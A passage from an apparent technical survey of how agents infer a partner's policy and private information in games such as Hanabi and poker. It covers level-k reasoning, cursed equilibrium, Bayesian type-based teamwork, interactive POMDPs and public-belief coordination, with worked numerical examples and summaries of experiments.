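The choice of level-0 policy matters a great deal in cooperative games. If a level-0 receiver plays any card their partner hints at, a level-1 partner will hint only at playable cards, so a level-2 receiver is sure that a hinted card is playable. If the level-0 receiver instead discards any hinted card, a level-1 partner will hint only at useless cards, and a level-2 receiver concludes that a hinted card is useless. If the level-0 receiver ignores hints and acts at random, a level-1 partner has no reason to prefer one hint to another, and hints never convey more than their literal information.

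*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) treats the starting policy and the mix of levels in the population as free parameters. It shows that if the starting policy can vary from player to player, even level-1 players can produce a wide range of behaviour. A good fit to data from one game is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the same starting policy also works in other games.

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that a player at level *k* expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels:

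$$\hat{\pi}_k(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} f(h)\, \pi_h(a \mid x)}{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} f(h)}$$

Here *f(h)* is the share of people at level *h*, usually a Poisson distribution. If its mean is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks 40% of partners are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Suppose level-0 partners hint half the time whatever you hold, and level-1 partners hint exactly when your card is playable. The chance of a hint is then 0.8 for a playable card and 0.2 for an unplayable one, so a hint raises your belief that the card is playable from 0.30 to 0.63. In a plain level-k model, the hint would raise it to 1.

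The Rational Speech Acts framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman developed to explain how people understand language, uses the literal meaning of a message as its starting point:

$$L_0(x \mid u) \propto \mathbf{1}[u \text{ is true of } x]\, P(x), \qquad S_1(u \mid x) \propto L_0(x \mid u)^{\alpha}, \qquad L_1(x \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid x)\, P(x)$$

The literal listener $L_0$ only rules out whatever the message *u* contradicts. The speaker $S_1$ prefers messages that would lead $L_0$ to the truth, with α in place of β. Some versions also penalize longer messages. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ applies Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker.

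Suppose you know that one of your cards is a red 2, a red 4 or a blue 2, each equally likely, and that a hint would touch no other card. Your partner says "red". A literal listener gives the red 2 and the red 4 a probability of 1/2 each. If the card is a red 4, "4" would identify it completely, so a speaker with α = 1 says "red" only a third of the time. If it is a red 2, "red" and "2" are equally informative, so the speaker says "red" half the time. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the red 2 a probability of 0.6, or 0.89 if α = 4. With α = 1, adding another level of reasoning, in which the speaker expects a pragmatic listener, raises the probability only from 0.60 to 0.64.

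The framework provides a natural starting point for interpreting hints, which level-k lacks, but it suits Hanabi imperfectly. It assumes a speaker who wants you to identify the card, whereas your partner wants the team to score and may say "red" because a red 2 is playable now. It also helps little in interpreting a discard, which has no literal meaning beyond the card it reveals.

### Neglecting the link

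All of these models connect the partner's action to what the partner knows. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, model people who partly miss the connection. Their players know how often others take each action, but underestimate how far the action depends on private information. In the notation used above, such an observer replaces the true policy with

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid x) = \chi\, \bar{\pi}(a) + (1 - \chi)\, \pi(a \mid x), \qquad \bar{\pi}(a) = \sum_{x'} P(x')\, \pi(a \mid x')$$

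The term $\bar{\pi}(a)$ is the partner's average behaviour across everything they might know, and χ, between 0 and 1, measures the neglect. In a cursed equilibrium every player responds optimally to beliefs of this kind. Eyster and Rabin show that the resulting posterior is a weighted average of the prior and the correct answer:

$$\hat{P}(x \mid a) = \chi\, P(x) + (1 - \chi)\, P(x \mid a)$$

With the 0.9 and 0.2 policy and χ at one half, a hint raises your belief from 0.30 to 0.48 instead of 0.66. At χ = 1 it stays at 0.30, as it would if your partner hinted at random. But a fully cursed person is still right about how often the partner hints, while a person who believes the partner is random may not be.

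Eyster and Rabin illustrate the cost with a used car at a fixed price of $1,000. Half of such cars are worthless, and the other half are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows whether the car is worthless and will sell it only if it is. A buyer who understands this refuses to buy. A cursed buyer thinks there is a χ/2 chance that a car offered for sale is good, values it at $1,500χ, and buys if χ is above two thirds.

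A fully cursed queen-holder in Kuhn poker would make the same mistake. After a bet, they would still put the probability that the opponent holds the king at 1/2, so they would call every time. This does no harm against an opponent who follows Kuhn's solution, because calling and folding are equally good. But an opponent who noticed could stop bluffing and bet every king, and the queen-holder would lose 2 each time instead of the 1 they would lose by folding.

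Cohen and Li separate neglect of the link between others' actions and their private information from the assumption that players have learned how others behave. In their example, player 1 sees whether conditions are good (probability 3/4) or bad, and joins a project only if they are good. Player 2 cannot see the conditions and must also decide whether to join. Joining along with player 1 yields 1, while joining alone yields −1 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones. Since player 1 stays out only when conditions are bad, player 2's expected payoff from joining is ¾(1) + ¼(−5) = −½. A cursed player 2 also expects player 1 to join with probability 3/4, but treats player 1's absence as unrelated to the conditions. Joining alone then seems to yield −2 on average, so the expected payoff from joining seems to be ¾(1) + ¼(−2) = ¼.

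A level-2 player stays out here no matter what the starting policy is, because they respond correctly to someone who has an obvious best choice. Cursed players join no matter how many steps they reason through. In level-k models the error is in the starting policy, while in Cohen and Li's model it recurs at every step.

### Testing whether people make the inference

In a well-known bargaining experiment, a buyer makes an offer for a company whose value to the seller is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller knows this value and accepts any offer above it. The company is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer. If the seller accepts an offer of *b*, the company is worth *b*/2 on average to the seller and 0.75*b* to the buyer, so any positive offer loses money on average. A fully cursed buyer would offer 0.375.

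Eyster and Rabin report that most participants in the original study offered between 0.5 and 0.75. In a later study, 20 rounds with feedback on earnings reduced the average offer only from 0.57 to 0.55. These offers are higher than even complete neglect predicts, so neglect cannot be the only cause. But unlike simple overeagerness, neglect predicts offers that are too low when the company values have a different range, and Cohen and Li report that a third team of experimenters produced errors in both directions.

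The bargaining game mixes the inference with awkward arithmetic. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, removed the arithmetic and told participants the other players' exact policies. A computer drew a ball from a jar with a known number of red and blue balls. Two computer voters saw its colour, and both voted red if it was red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a stated probability and red otherwise. The participant voted without seeing the ball and won $2 if the majority vote matched its colour.

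The right vote is always blue, however many red balls are in the jar, because the computers' votes already decide the outcome if the ball is red. The participant's vote can only matter if the ball is blue. Without feedback, 79% of participants still failed to vote blue after many rounds, and about half still failed to do so even with detailed feedback.

Esponda and Vespa then showed new participants the computers' votes before they chose. One red vote and one blue vote can only mean that the ball is blue, and only 22% failed to infer this. When the people who had succeeded went on to the original version, 79% of them got it wrong. They did not think to make the same inference from a split vote they had to imagine.

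Eyster and Rabin had suspected this, writing that people are probably more likely to ignore what an action reveals when they have not observed it. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) builds the distinction into a theory in which players make inferences from actions they have seen and neglect those from hypothetical ones. On this view, a Hanabi player should find it easier to interpret a hint they have just received than to choose one. Choosing is closer to the hypothetical case, because the player has to work out what their partner would conclude from a hint not yet given.

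In social learning experiments, people take turns guessing a hidden fact, each with a private clue and a view of the earlier guesses. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and found that when the evidence favoured following others over their own clue, people usually failed to do so. On average they went against their clue only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified it. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that Weizsäcker estimated the clues' reliability from the data instead of using the true figures, which participants had been told, and that his test could therefore detect errors that are not there.

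It is also unclear whether people wrongly believe that others act without regard to their information, or know better and fail to use what they know. Cohen and Li favour the second explanation, citing a 2025 experiment in which people bid in auctions against computers that copied the bidders' own past behaviour. These bidders had every reason to know that their opponent's bids depended on its information, and the results counted against the idea that cursed players believe otherwise. If Cohen and Li are right, giving people a better partner model will not be enough to improve their inferences.

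### Limited belief propagation

Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, suggest why knowing a partner's policy may not help. They represent the situation as a network of causes and effects, and inference as moving along its links one at a time. In their model, a person can take only a limited number of steps, and fewer when starting from something imagined than from something observed.

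Their main example is an auction in which two bidders each have a private clue about an object's value. Bidder 1's clue $t_1$ influences her bid $b_1$, her rival's clue $t_2$ influences his bid $b_2$, and the two bids determine the result *z*:

$$t_1 \to b_1 \to z \leftarrow b_2 \leftarrow t_2$$

To bid well, a bidder should infer her rival's bid $b_2$ from the fact that she would win, and his clue $t_2$ from his bid. The correct belief is therefore $p(t_2 \mid b_2)\, p(b_2 \mid z, b_1)\, p(z \mid b_1)$. Suppose she can make two steps of inference from what she knows but none from what she only imagines. She can still work out her chance of winning, $p(z \mid b_1)$, but she can't infer anything about her rival from winning, because it is hypothetical. Her belief becomes $p(t_2)\, p(b_2)\, p(z \mid b_1)$. She treats his clue as average even when she wins with a low bid, so she overpays. In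 an open auction, where the price rises publicly and she sees his bid, his clue is one step from something she knows, and her belief is correct. In experiments, people do bid more sensibly in open auctions.

The same approach can explain errors about actions that people can see. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. If the contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the prize is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2. Switching therefore wins with probability 2/3, but most participants in a 1998 experiment did not switch. Ellis and Spiegler suggest that people reason from the opened door but ignore how their own first pick limited the host's choice, so the prize seems equally likely to be behind either closed door. A Hanabi player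 makes a similar mistake by interpreting a hint without considering which hints were available.

The model is flexible because the researcher chooses which links a person can follow and in what order. Ellis and Spiegler mostly use it to organise known experimental results, but it also makes some predictions that could fail. If each variable in a chain causes the next, a person who sees the first and has correct beliefs about a distant one must also be right about all those in between. Ellis and Spiegler also show that a person who adds some of the missing links, but not all of them, can end up making worse decisions.

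## Inferring the partner's policy and its private information together

So far, the observer has settled on one model of the partner before interpreting an action. An observer who cannot choose between several models can treat the partner's policy as unknown too, assign each possible policy a probability, and use the partner's actions to update its beliefs about both the policy and the private information.

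### The joint posterior

Let θ stand for a policy your partner might be following and *x*, as before, for what they can see and you cannot. After they take action *a*, the probability of each pair is

$$P(x, \theta \mid a) \propto \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, P(x)\, P(\theta)$$

This is the earlier update with one extra factor, the prior over policies. It assumes that the cards and the policy are independent before the action, which is reasonable after a fair shuffle.

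Take the card with a 0.3 chance of being playable. Suppose your partner uses one of two conventions from the earlier comparison of partner models, and you think them equally likely. The play convention has hint probabilities of 0.9 for a playable card and 0.2 for an unplayable one, and the warning convention has 0.1 and 0.8. Your partner hints, and the four products are:

| | Play convention | Warning convention | Total |
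|---|---|---|---|
| Card is playable | 0.135 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Card is not playable | 0.070 | 0.280 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.205 | 0.295 | 0.50 |

After the hint, your belief that the card is playable is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30, the same as before. For the present card, only the average of the candidate policies, weighted by their probabilities, matters. Under that average, your partner hints half the time whatever you hold, so the hint has the same effect as one from a partner who hints at random.

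You have learned a little about the convention, though. The probability of the play convention falls from 0.50 to 0.41, because most cards are unplayable and the warning convention produces more hints for those. Finding out either the convention or whether the card is playable would now tell you a lot about the other, because the card's chance of being playable is still 0.66 under the play convention and 0.05 under the warning convention.

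Suppose you play the card and it is playable. Only the first row of the table is still possible, so the probability of the play convention rises to 0.135/0.15, or 0.9. If your partner now hints at a new card with the same prior of 0.3, the averaged hint probabilities are 0.82 for a playable card and 0.26 for an unplayable one, so your belief that the new card is playable rises to about 0.57. It would have risen to 0.66 if you had been sure of the convention. If the first card had been unplayable, the probability of the play convention would have dropped to 0.2, and the next hint would have lowered your belief to 0.14.

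If you never find out what any of the cards were, you can still count hints. When each turn concerns a new card, a partner using the play convention hints on 41% of turns and one using the warning convention on 59%, so counting will eventually show which convention is more likely. This is slower than seeing the cards. A single revealed card gave you odds of 9 to 1, and to get the same odds from counting, you would need to see about six more silences than hints.

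Counting hints also works only because you know that 30% of cards are playable and have considered just two policies. If three cards in seven were playable, both conventions would produce hints half the time. A partner who hints on 41% of turns without looking at your cards hints as often as one who uses the play convention. Without feedback on the hidden information, you can learn how often your partner hints but not which of these two partners you have, however many hints you see.

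### Unknown partners in games with nothing hidden

The problem is easier when the partner has no private information. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that don't know the partner's strategy or the payoffs of the game, but do see the state, every action and every reward. Their agent keeps one distribution over models of the game and another over the partner's strategies:

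$$P'_M(m) \propto \Pr(t, r \mid s, a, m)\, P_M(m), \qquad P'_S(\sigma) \propto \Pr(a^j \mid s, h, \sigma)\, P_S(\sigma)$$

Here *a* is the pair of actions taken in state *s*, $a^j$ is the partner's action, *t* and *r* are the next state and the rewards, and *h* is the relevant history. Each likelihood contains only one of the two unknowns, the strategy σ for the partner's action and the game *m* for the outcome, so the agent can update each belief separately. In the hint example, the likelihood $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ contains both unknowns, so the agent cannot update the beliefs separately.

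The agent also plans ahead with its beliefs. If *b* is its current belief and *b′* the belief it will have after seeing what happens, the value of an action is

$$Q(a^i, b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma V(b') \,\big], \qquad V(b) = \max_{a^i} Q(a^i, b)$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. An action that will reveal something useful about the partner gets credit for the better decisions that follow. An exact solution is infeasible for most games, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tried two approximations. One looks a single step ahead. The other adds to each action's estimated value an estimate of what the agent would gain by learning its true value.

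They tested both in a penalty game, where two players each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. Matching on the first or third action pays 10, and matching on the second pays 2. If one player chooses the first and the other the third, both lose 20. Every other combination pays nothing. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose any of the three actions expects −3.3 from the first or third and 0.67 from the second. Cautious players can therefore get stuck on the payoff of 2.

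Three earlier learning rules, designed to push players towards the best equilibrium, found it in almost all of the 30 runs. However, they incurred so many penalties while learning that both Bayesian agents earned significantly more total discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent that estimated the gain from perfect information reached a best equilibrium in 25 runs and the one-step agent in 14. WoLF-PHC, a general-purpose learner, also beat the three specialised rules, and at a discount factor of 0.75 it beat one of the Bayesian agents.

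When the penalty was 100, Bayesian agents with good prior information about the rewards settled for the payoff of 2 in 22 and 23 of the 30 runs. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier regard this as a risk the agent takes knowingly, since searching for a higher payoff may lose more reward than it gains.

Their theory allows the partner's strategy to depend on the whole history, but in the experiments the agents assumed that the partner would choose each action as often as it had in the past. This assumption was false because the partner was also learning, but the agents still did well.

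### Folded hands in poker

Poker has both unknowns, and it often withholds the feedback. When either player folds, the opponent's cards usually stay hidden. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, handle this by treating hands differently according to how they end:

$$P(\beta \mid O) \propto P(\beta) \prod_{\text{shown}} \prod_i \beta(b_i \mid D, z_i) \prod_{\text{folded}} \sum_{D'} \prod_i \beta(b_i \mid D', z_i)$$

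β is the opponent's strategy, $b_i$ their *i*-th decision in a hand, $z_i$ the public cards and bets before it, and *D* their private cards. If the players show their cards, the likelihood is the probability that this strategy would have made those decisions with those cards. If someone folds, the observer adds up the likelihoods for every set of cards *D′* the opponent could have held, weighted equally because the shuffle is fair.

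Kuhn's three-card poker game shows how hidden cards limit what a bet reveals about an opponent's policy. Suppose you hold the queen and think two kinds of opponent are equally likely. Both always bet the king, but one never bluffs and the other bets the jack a third of the time. Given your queen, the first bets with probability 1/2 and the bluffer with probability 2/3. If your opponent bets and you fold without seeing the card, the probability that you are facing the bluffer rises only from 0.50 to 0.57. If you call and see a jack, it rises to 1, and if you see a king, it stays at 0.50.

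Southey and colleagues tested the method mainly on Leduc hold'em, a game they built with a six-card deck and two rounds of betting. At the start of each match their program drew 1,000 strategies at random from its prior, then reweighted them after every hand. They compared three ways of using the weights:

- play the best response to the whole weighted mixture;
- play the best response to the single most probable strategy;
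- pick one strategy at random according to the weights and play the best response to it, a method known as Thompson sampling.

Against opponents drawn from the prior they assumed, all three Bayesian methods won clearly more over 200 hands than Vexbot, then a leading opponent-modelling program, which estimated behaviour from observed frequencies without a prior. Southey and colleagues say this is the easiest possible test for a Bayesian method because the prior is correct by construction.

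Vexbot's weakness was that it could wrongly come to believe its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then fold, so it never saw the cards that would have corrected the belief. A prior that keeps some weight on bluffing protects against this, and so does Thompson sampling, which occasionally acts as if the opponent were playing a less likely strategy and so reveals more cards.

The full game of Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, and a player will almost never meet the same situation twice. Keeping a separate belief for each situation would teach the player nothing useful. Southey and colleagues instead used a prior designed by an expert, with ten adjustable quantities, such as how often the opponent bluffs compared with the theoretical optimum. One observed bluff then changes predictions throughout the game. Over 200 hands, their method did about as well as Vexbot, and slightly better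 toward the end.

### Types in ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building a single agent that can work well with teammates it doesn't know. A common approach starts with a list of "types". The word comes from Harsanyi, but here a type is a complete rule for behaviour that maps the history of play to action probabilities. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) describe the general method in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. The agent weights each type by its prior multiplied by the probabilities of the observed actions under that type. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, averaged over the types with these weights and over possible futures.

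The list of types can come from an expert, from a program that generates strategies for a given game, or from records of earlier teammates. Barrett, Stone and colleagues tried the type-based method in a pursuit game on a grid, and later used machine learning to extract types from records. The method has an advantage over learning from scratch because each type is a complete policy, so the agent can plan for situations it has never seen the teammate face. But the agent must compute every type's predictions at every step, and the work of looking ahead grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states.

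Albrecht and colleagues tested the method on 78 repeated two-player games with two actions per player, giving the agent ten candidate types for the other player, including the true one. The agent often identified the true type within three to five rounds. The prior still affected long-run payoffs, because it determined the agent's opening moves and the other player adapted to them. A prior that favoured types that would give the agent high payoffs consistently raised its payoffs, although the prior had no influence on the other player's actual type.

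A short list of types may miss behaviours that fall between them. Albrecht and colleagues suggest giving each type adjustable parameters so that it covers a range of behaviour, and *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) explores this idea.

### Learning the belief with neural networks

An agent can also learn its own description of partners instead of starting from a list. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, present a method called MeLIBA, which trains three networks together on partners sampled from a chosen population:

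- An encoder takes the history of play and outputs a mean and a variance for a few hidden variables that describe the partner. This is the belief.
- A decoder uses those variables to predict the partner's future actions. Training improves the predictions and penalises large changes from the previous belief, so each belief acts as the prior for the next.
- A policy network chooses the agent's action from the current state and the belief, including the variance, so it can act differently when it is unsure.

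The hidden variables describe the partner's "character", which stays fixed, and its "mental state", which can change at every step. The changing mental state lets the model represent a partner who responds to the agent's actions.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested this on the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and −1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. The partner was one of three programs, which swerved after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. The best plan over 13 rounds is to keep swerving until the partner does, which reveals its program. From then on, the agent should swerve just enough times to make the partner swerve next, then go straight and get 8.

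MeLIBA learned this plan. One of its two hidden variables distinguished the three programs, and the other kept a count of the swerves. A version without the second variable couldn't solve the game, because a fixed variable can't represent a partner whose behavior depends on a changing count.

In a second game, two agents collected coloured coins on a grid and took them to matching banks. The partner preferred one colour, or alternated, and the agent did best by working out the preference and collecting other colours. MeLIBA scored 10.1. A recurrent network with the same access to past play, but no training in predicting the partner, scored 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3. MeLIBA without the changing variable scored 10.0, so the variable made almost no difference in this game.

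In both games the agent sees the full state and all of the partner's actions, so only the policy is hidden. Later methods let the agent play with a limited view. ODITS (2021) still trains it beforehand in a version of the game where it can see everything. *RecBayes* (2025) removes that stage. Its agent never needs to see the full state or its teammates' actions, and infers what kind of team it has joined from its own limited view. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) deals with limited views in teams whose membership changes during play.

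### When the beliefs converge

The central result, from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), is that players in an infinitely repeated game who update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule will eventually predict future play accurately. If they also respond optimally to those beliefs, their play converges to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Both results assume that any event with positive probability under the true strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. Giving the true strategies positive prior weight, which game theorists call a grain of truth, is enough to meet this condition.

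A continuous prior can give every exact strategy probability zero and still work in practice. Someone who thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely gives the true bias probability zero, but their forecasts still approach it as they see more tosses. Problems arise when the prior excludes a region around the true strategy.

You can predict a partner's actions accurately without knowing its policy. Albrecht and colleagues, who extend the theorem to games with changing states, give the example of two types who cooperate as long as you do. If you defect, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Suppose you defect once and the partner switches immediately. If the types were equally likely before, the second now has probability 5/6. Both types will defect from now on, so you will predict every later action correctly, but the probability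 will stay at 5/6.

This matters a lot when the partner has private information, because the guarantee covers only what the observer sees. In the hint example, an observer who never saw the cards would learn to expect a hint on 41% of turns. That forecast would be exactly right, but the observer might still not know whether a hint meant "play".

### Partners outside the hypothesis set

If none of the candidate policies is correct, your beliefs still add up to 1, and you can still become very confident in one of them. Suppose your partner hints half the time regardless of your cards, and you consider only the play and warning conventions. Every card is eventually revealed. The evidence favours neither convention on average, but each revealed card multiplies the odds by 9 or 4 in one direction or the other, and the steps accumulate like a random walk. After 100 cards, there is a nearly four-in-five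 chance that you are at least 99% sure of one of the two conventions, and which one it is depends on luck.

In Southey and colleagues' poker experiments, the program's prior fitted an equilibrium player badly, yet one of its 1,000 sampled strategies outweighed all the others in under 20 hands against that player. As Albrecht and colleagues explain, a posterior measures how likely the candidates are relative to one another. A type with probability 0.99 can therefore still be wrong.

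The harm this does depends on the task. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent succeeds once it chooses the same side as the partner on the same turn. If the agent's two hypotheses are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeating", both are wrong, but both predict right on the second turn, so the agent succeeds. If its only hypothesis is "right, left, repeating", it chooses the wrong side every time and never succeeds.

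An observer can test a hypothesis without comparing it with others. In the random-hints example, the play convention predicts hints for 90% of playable cards, but the observer would see hints for about 50%. Albrecht and colleagues give a general algorithm for such tests. It simulates many action sequences from the hypothesised policy, scores how well each fits the policy's predictions, and rejects the hypothesis if the real actions' score differs too much from the simulated scores.

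The test was almost always right with most scoring methods in 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half of which had a correct hypothesis. The exception was a score that compared only the overall frequency of each action. It did very badly at detecting wrong hypotheses because the experiment's random policies all had similar ones.

The test worked less well on policies that react to the other player. The agent never took some actions, so the test could not detect a hypothesis that was wrong only about how the partner would respond to them. Detection improved considerably when the agent acted at random. Probing a partner this way sacrifices some reward in a real game, but the agent needs to try unusual moves to check its model of the partner's replies to them.

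### Partners who change

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the partner follows the same policy throughout. Suppose one type always plays A and another always plays B, and the partner switches between them at random. After one A and one B, the likelihood of each type is zero and the posterior is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the likelihoods up instead of multiplying them:

$$P(\theta \mid H) \propto P(\theta) \sum_{k} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$$

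With these two types, the sum recovers the proportion of time the partner spends as each. But if the types sometimes choose the same action, the sum can be wrong even for a partner who never changes type. If one type always plays A, the other plays A half the time, and the partner is the first type, the sum settles on 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1 and 0. Albrecht and colleagues therefore recommend the sum only for types that rarely choose the same action and hardly ever randomise.

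A partner who learns is harder to model than one who switches at random, because their next action depends on your behavior. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies a player who starts with a uniform belief about how likely the opponent is to cooperate after cooperation and after defection. The player updates this belief every round, then copies the strategy it thinks the opponent is most likely using. Against an opponent with fixed probabilities, the belief converges, and the strategy resists invasion by many selfish ones. When both players use it, neither belief can converge, because neither player's strategy is fixed.

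A strategy that learns also maps each history to action probabilities, so in principle the prior can include it. MeLIBA relies on this for partners who adapt within a game, though it assumes that they forget everything before the next one. When two Bayesian players face each other, each needs a prior that includes the other's learning rule. But that rule is the best response to a prior that must in turn include the first player's rule, so the set of candidate strategies has to contain the best responses to beliefs about its own members. Several economists proved that, under various natural conditions, no reasonably rich set does. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* summarizes their results as showing that in certain games, players cannot predict correctly while also responding optimally to their predictions.

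*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) was the first to construct a large set of policies that works. It uses a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, choosing at random where a definite answer would be contradictory. Players who respond optimally to their beliefs may stop exploring too early and never learn to act well, so the main result is instead that players who use Thompson sampling converge to an approximate equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to any computable game in which players move in sequence, including games whose rules the players don't know at the start. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settles on the right answer, but there is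 no way to tell when it has.

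## The public belief and the Bayesian Action Decoder

To apply Bayes' rule to a partner's action, you need the probability that they would have taken it, which depends on what they believed. In Hanabi, a partner who thinks you already know that a card is playable won't spend a hint token telling you. To interpret why they gave no hint, you need a belief about what they think you believe. They interpret your actions the same way, so their view of your beliefs depends on what they think you believe about theirs, and so on.

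Harsanyi's lottery deals with this regress when the players' types are fixed at the start. In a long game, every move changes what each player believes, so each would have to track the other's beliefs as well as their own. Hu and Foerster trace this difficulty to policies that take a player's private belief as an input, because anyone interpreting that player's actions then needs a belief about that belief.

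### Nesting the beliefs

One response is to model the whole hierarchy. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) does this by extending the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the one-player version of the Dec-POMDP. In a POMDP, the player can forget the history and keep only a belief about the current state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains why that belief is not enough with two players. A lone player's history contains all the evidence it has about the state, but a player in a two-player game must also predict what the other will do, which depends on a history it hasn't seen.

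In an interactive POMDP, a player holds beliefs jointly about the physical state and a model of the other player. The model can be simple, such as a player who picks every action with equal probability. It can also describe a rational player with preferences and beliefs, which may include beliefs about models of the first player.

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. On each turn, each of two players either opens a door or listens, which has a penalty of 1. A listener hears the tiger growl on the correct side 85% of the time. If either player opens a door, the tiger is again placed behind a random door, and a listener has a 90% chance of correctly hearing which door creaked.

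A player on the last turn should open a door only if they are more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes them 85% sure, and two from the same side make them 97% sure. But those growls are useless if the other player has opened a door since. Whether the other player did depends on how sure they were, so the first player needs a belief about the other player's belief about the tiger.

If the other player's preferences are known, the update after each turn is

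$$b_i'(s', b_j') \propto \sum_{s,\, b_j} b_i(s, b_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid b_j)\, P(s', o_i \mid s, a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j} P(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j)\, P(b_j' \mid b_j, a_j, o_j)$$

Here *i* is you, *j* is the other player, *s* is the physical state, and *o* is what a player observes. For each pair of physical state and other player's belief that you thought possible, you work out what a player with that belief would do and check how well the result fits what you observed. Then you update the other player's belief for each observation they might have made. If they are modelling you too, their update includes an update of your beliefs.

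A program can only approximate the exact answer when beliefs are nested infinitely, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a chosen level. A level-0 player has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other player's actions as noise. A level-1 player has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models of the other player, and so on. As in level-k models, a player at any level may fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply.

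If each level considers *M* models, a player at level *l* has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. Even one POMDP is hard to solve. With a fixed number of turns, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. With no limit on the number of turns, no algorithm can solve every case.

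Later work tried to reduce the computation needed for planning. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random samples to approximate the version with a finite number of levels. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) plans in polynomial time by predicting the other player's actions as if that player could see the whole state. That assumption wouldn't suit Hanabi, because a partner who could see their own cards would never need a hint.

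### A coordinator who sees only public information

Teammates who agree on their policies in advance can avoid the regress. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees all the public information but no private information. Because the coordinator cannot choose good actions without knowing what each player privately knows, it gives each player a partial policy, which assigns an action to each piece of private information the player might have. The player then takes the action assigned to the information they have.

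Garrido-Merchán gives a small example. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the other door, and they get a penalty if they split up. Each rescuer has four partial policies: always go left, always go right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. The coordinator compares the 16 pairs.

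- If splitting up costs 2, the best plan is for both to follow their signals, which earns 5.36 on average.
- If it costs 20, following the signals earns −0.4, and the best plan is for both to go to the same fixed door, which earns 0.

Someone who saw both signals could earn 6.0 in either case. The coordinator can't match that, but it does as well as any two rescuers who can't share their signals.

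Nayyar and colleagues prove that this is true in general. Any deterministic policy that a player could follow on their own maps public and private information to an action. Once the public information is given, the policy becomes a rule from private information to action, which the coordinator can announce as a partial policy. Conversely, the coordinator's choice depends only on public information, so every player can work it out without being told. Either way, the players take the same actions for every deal of the cards, so their expected score is the same. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, describe this as each player carrying an identical copy of the coordinator.

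The coordinator also shortens the search for good policies. Suppose each of two players sees one shared bit and one private bit, then chooses between two actions. Each player has 2⁴ = 16 policies, so a direct search compares 256 pairs. The coordinator can instead search separately for each value of the shared bit, comparing 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of partial policies each time, or 32 in all.

In a longer game, the coordinator is a single player in a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the physical state and everyone's private information, and the coordinator's actions are partial policies. Like any single player, it can replace the history with a belief, which in this case is the public belief $\mathcal{B}$. The value of a public belief is then

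$$V_t(\mathcal{B}) = \max_{\hat\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + V_{t+1}(\mathcal{B}') \,\big], \qquad \mathcal{B}' = \eta(\mathcal{B}, \hat\pi, z)$$

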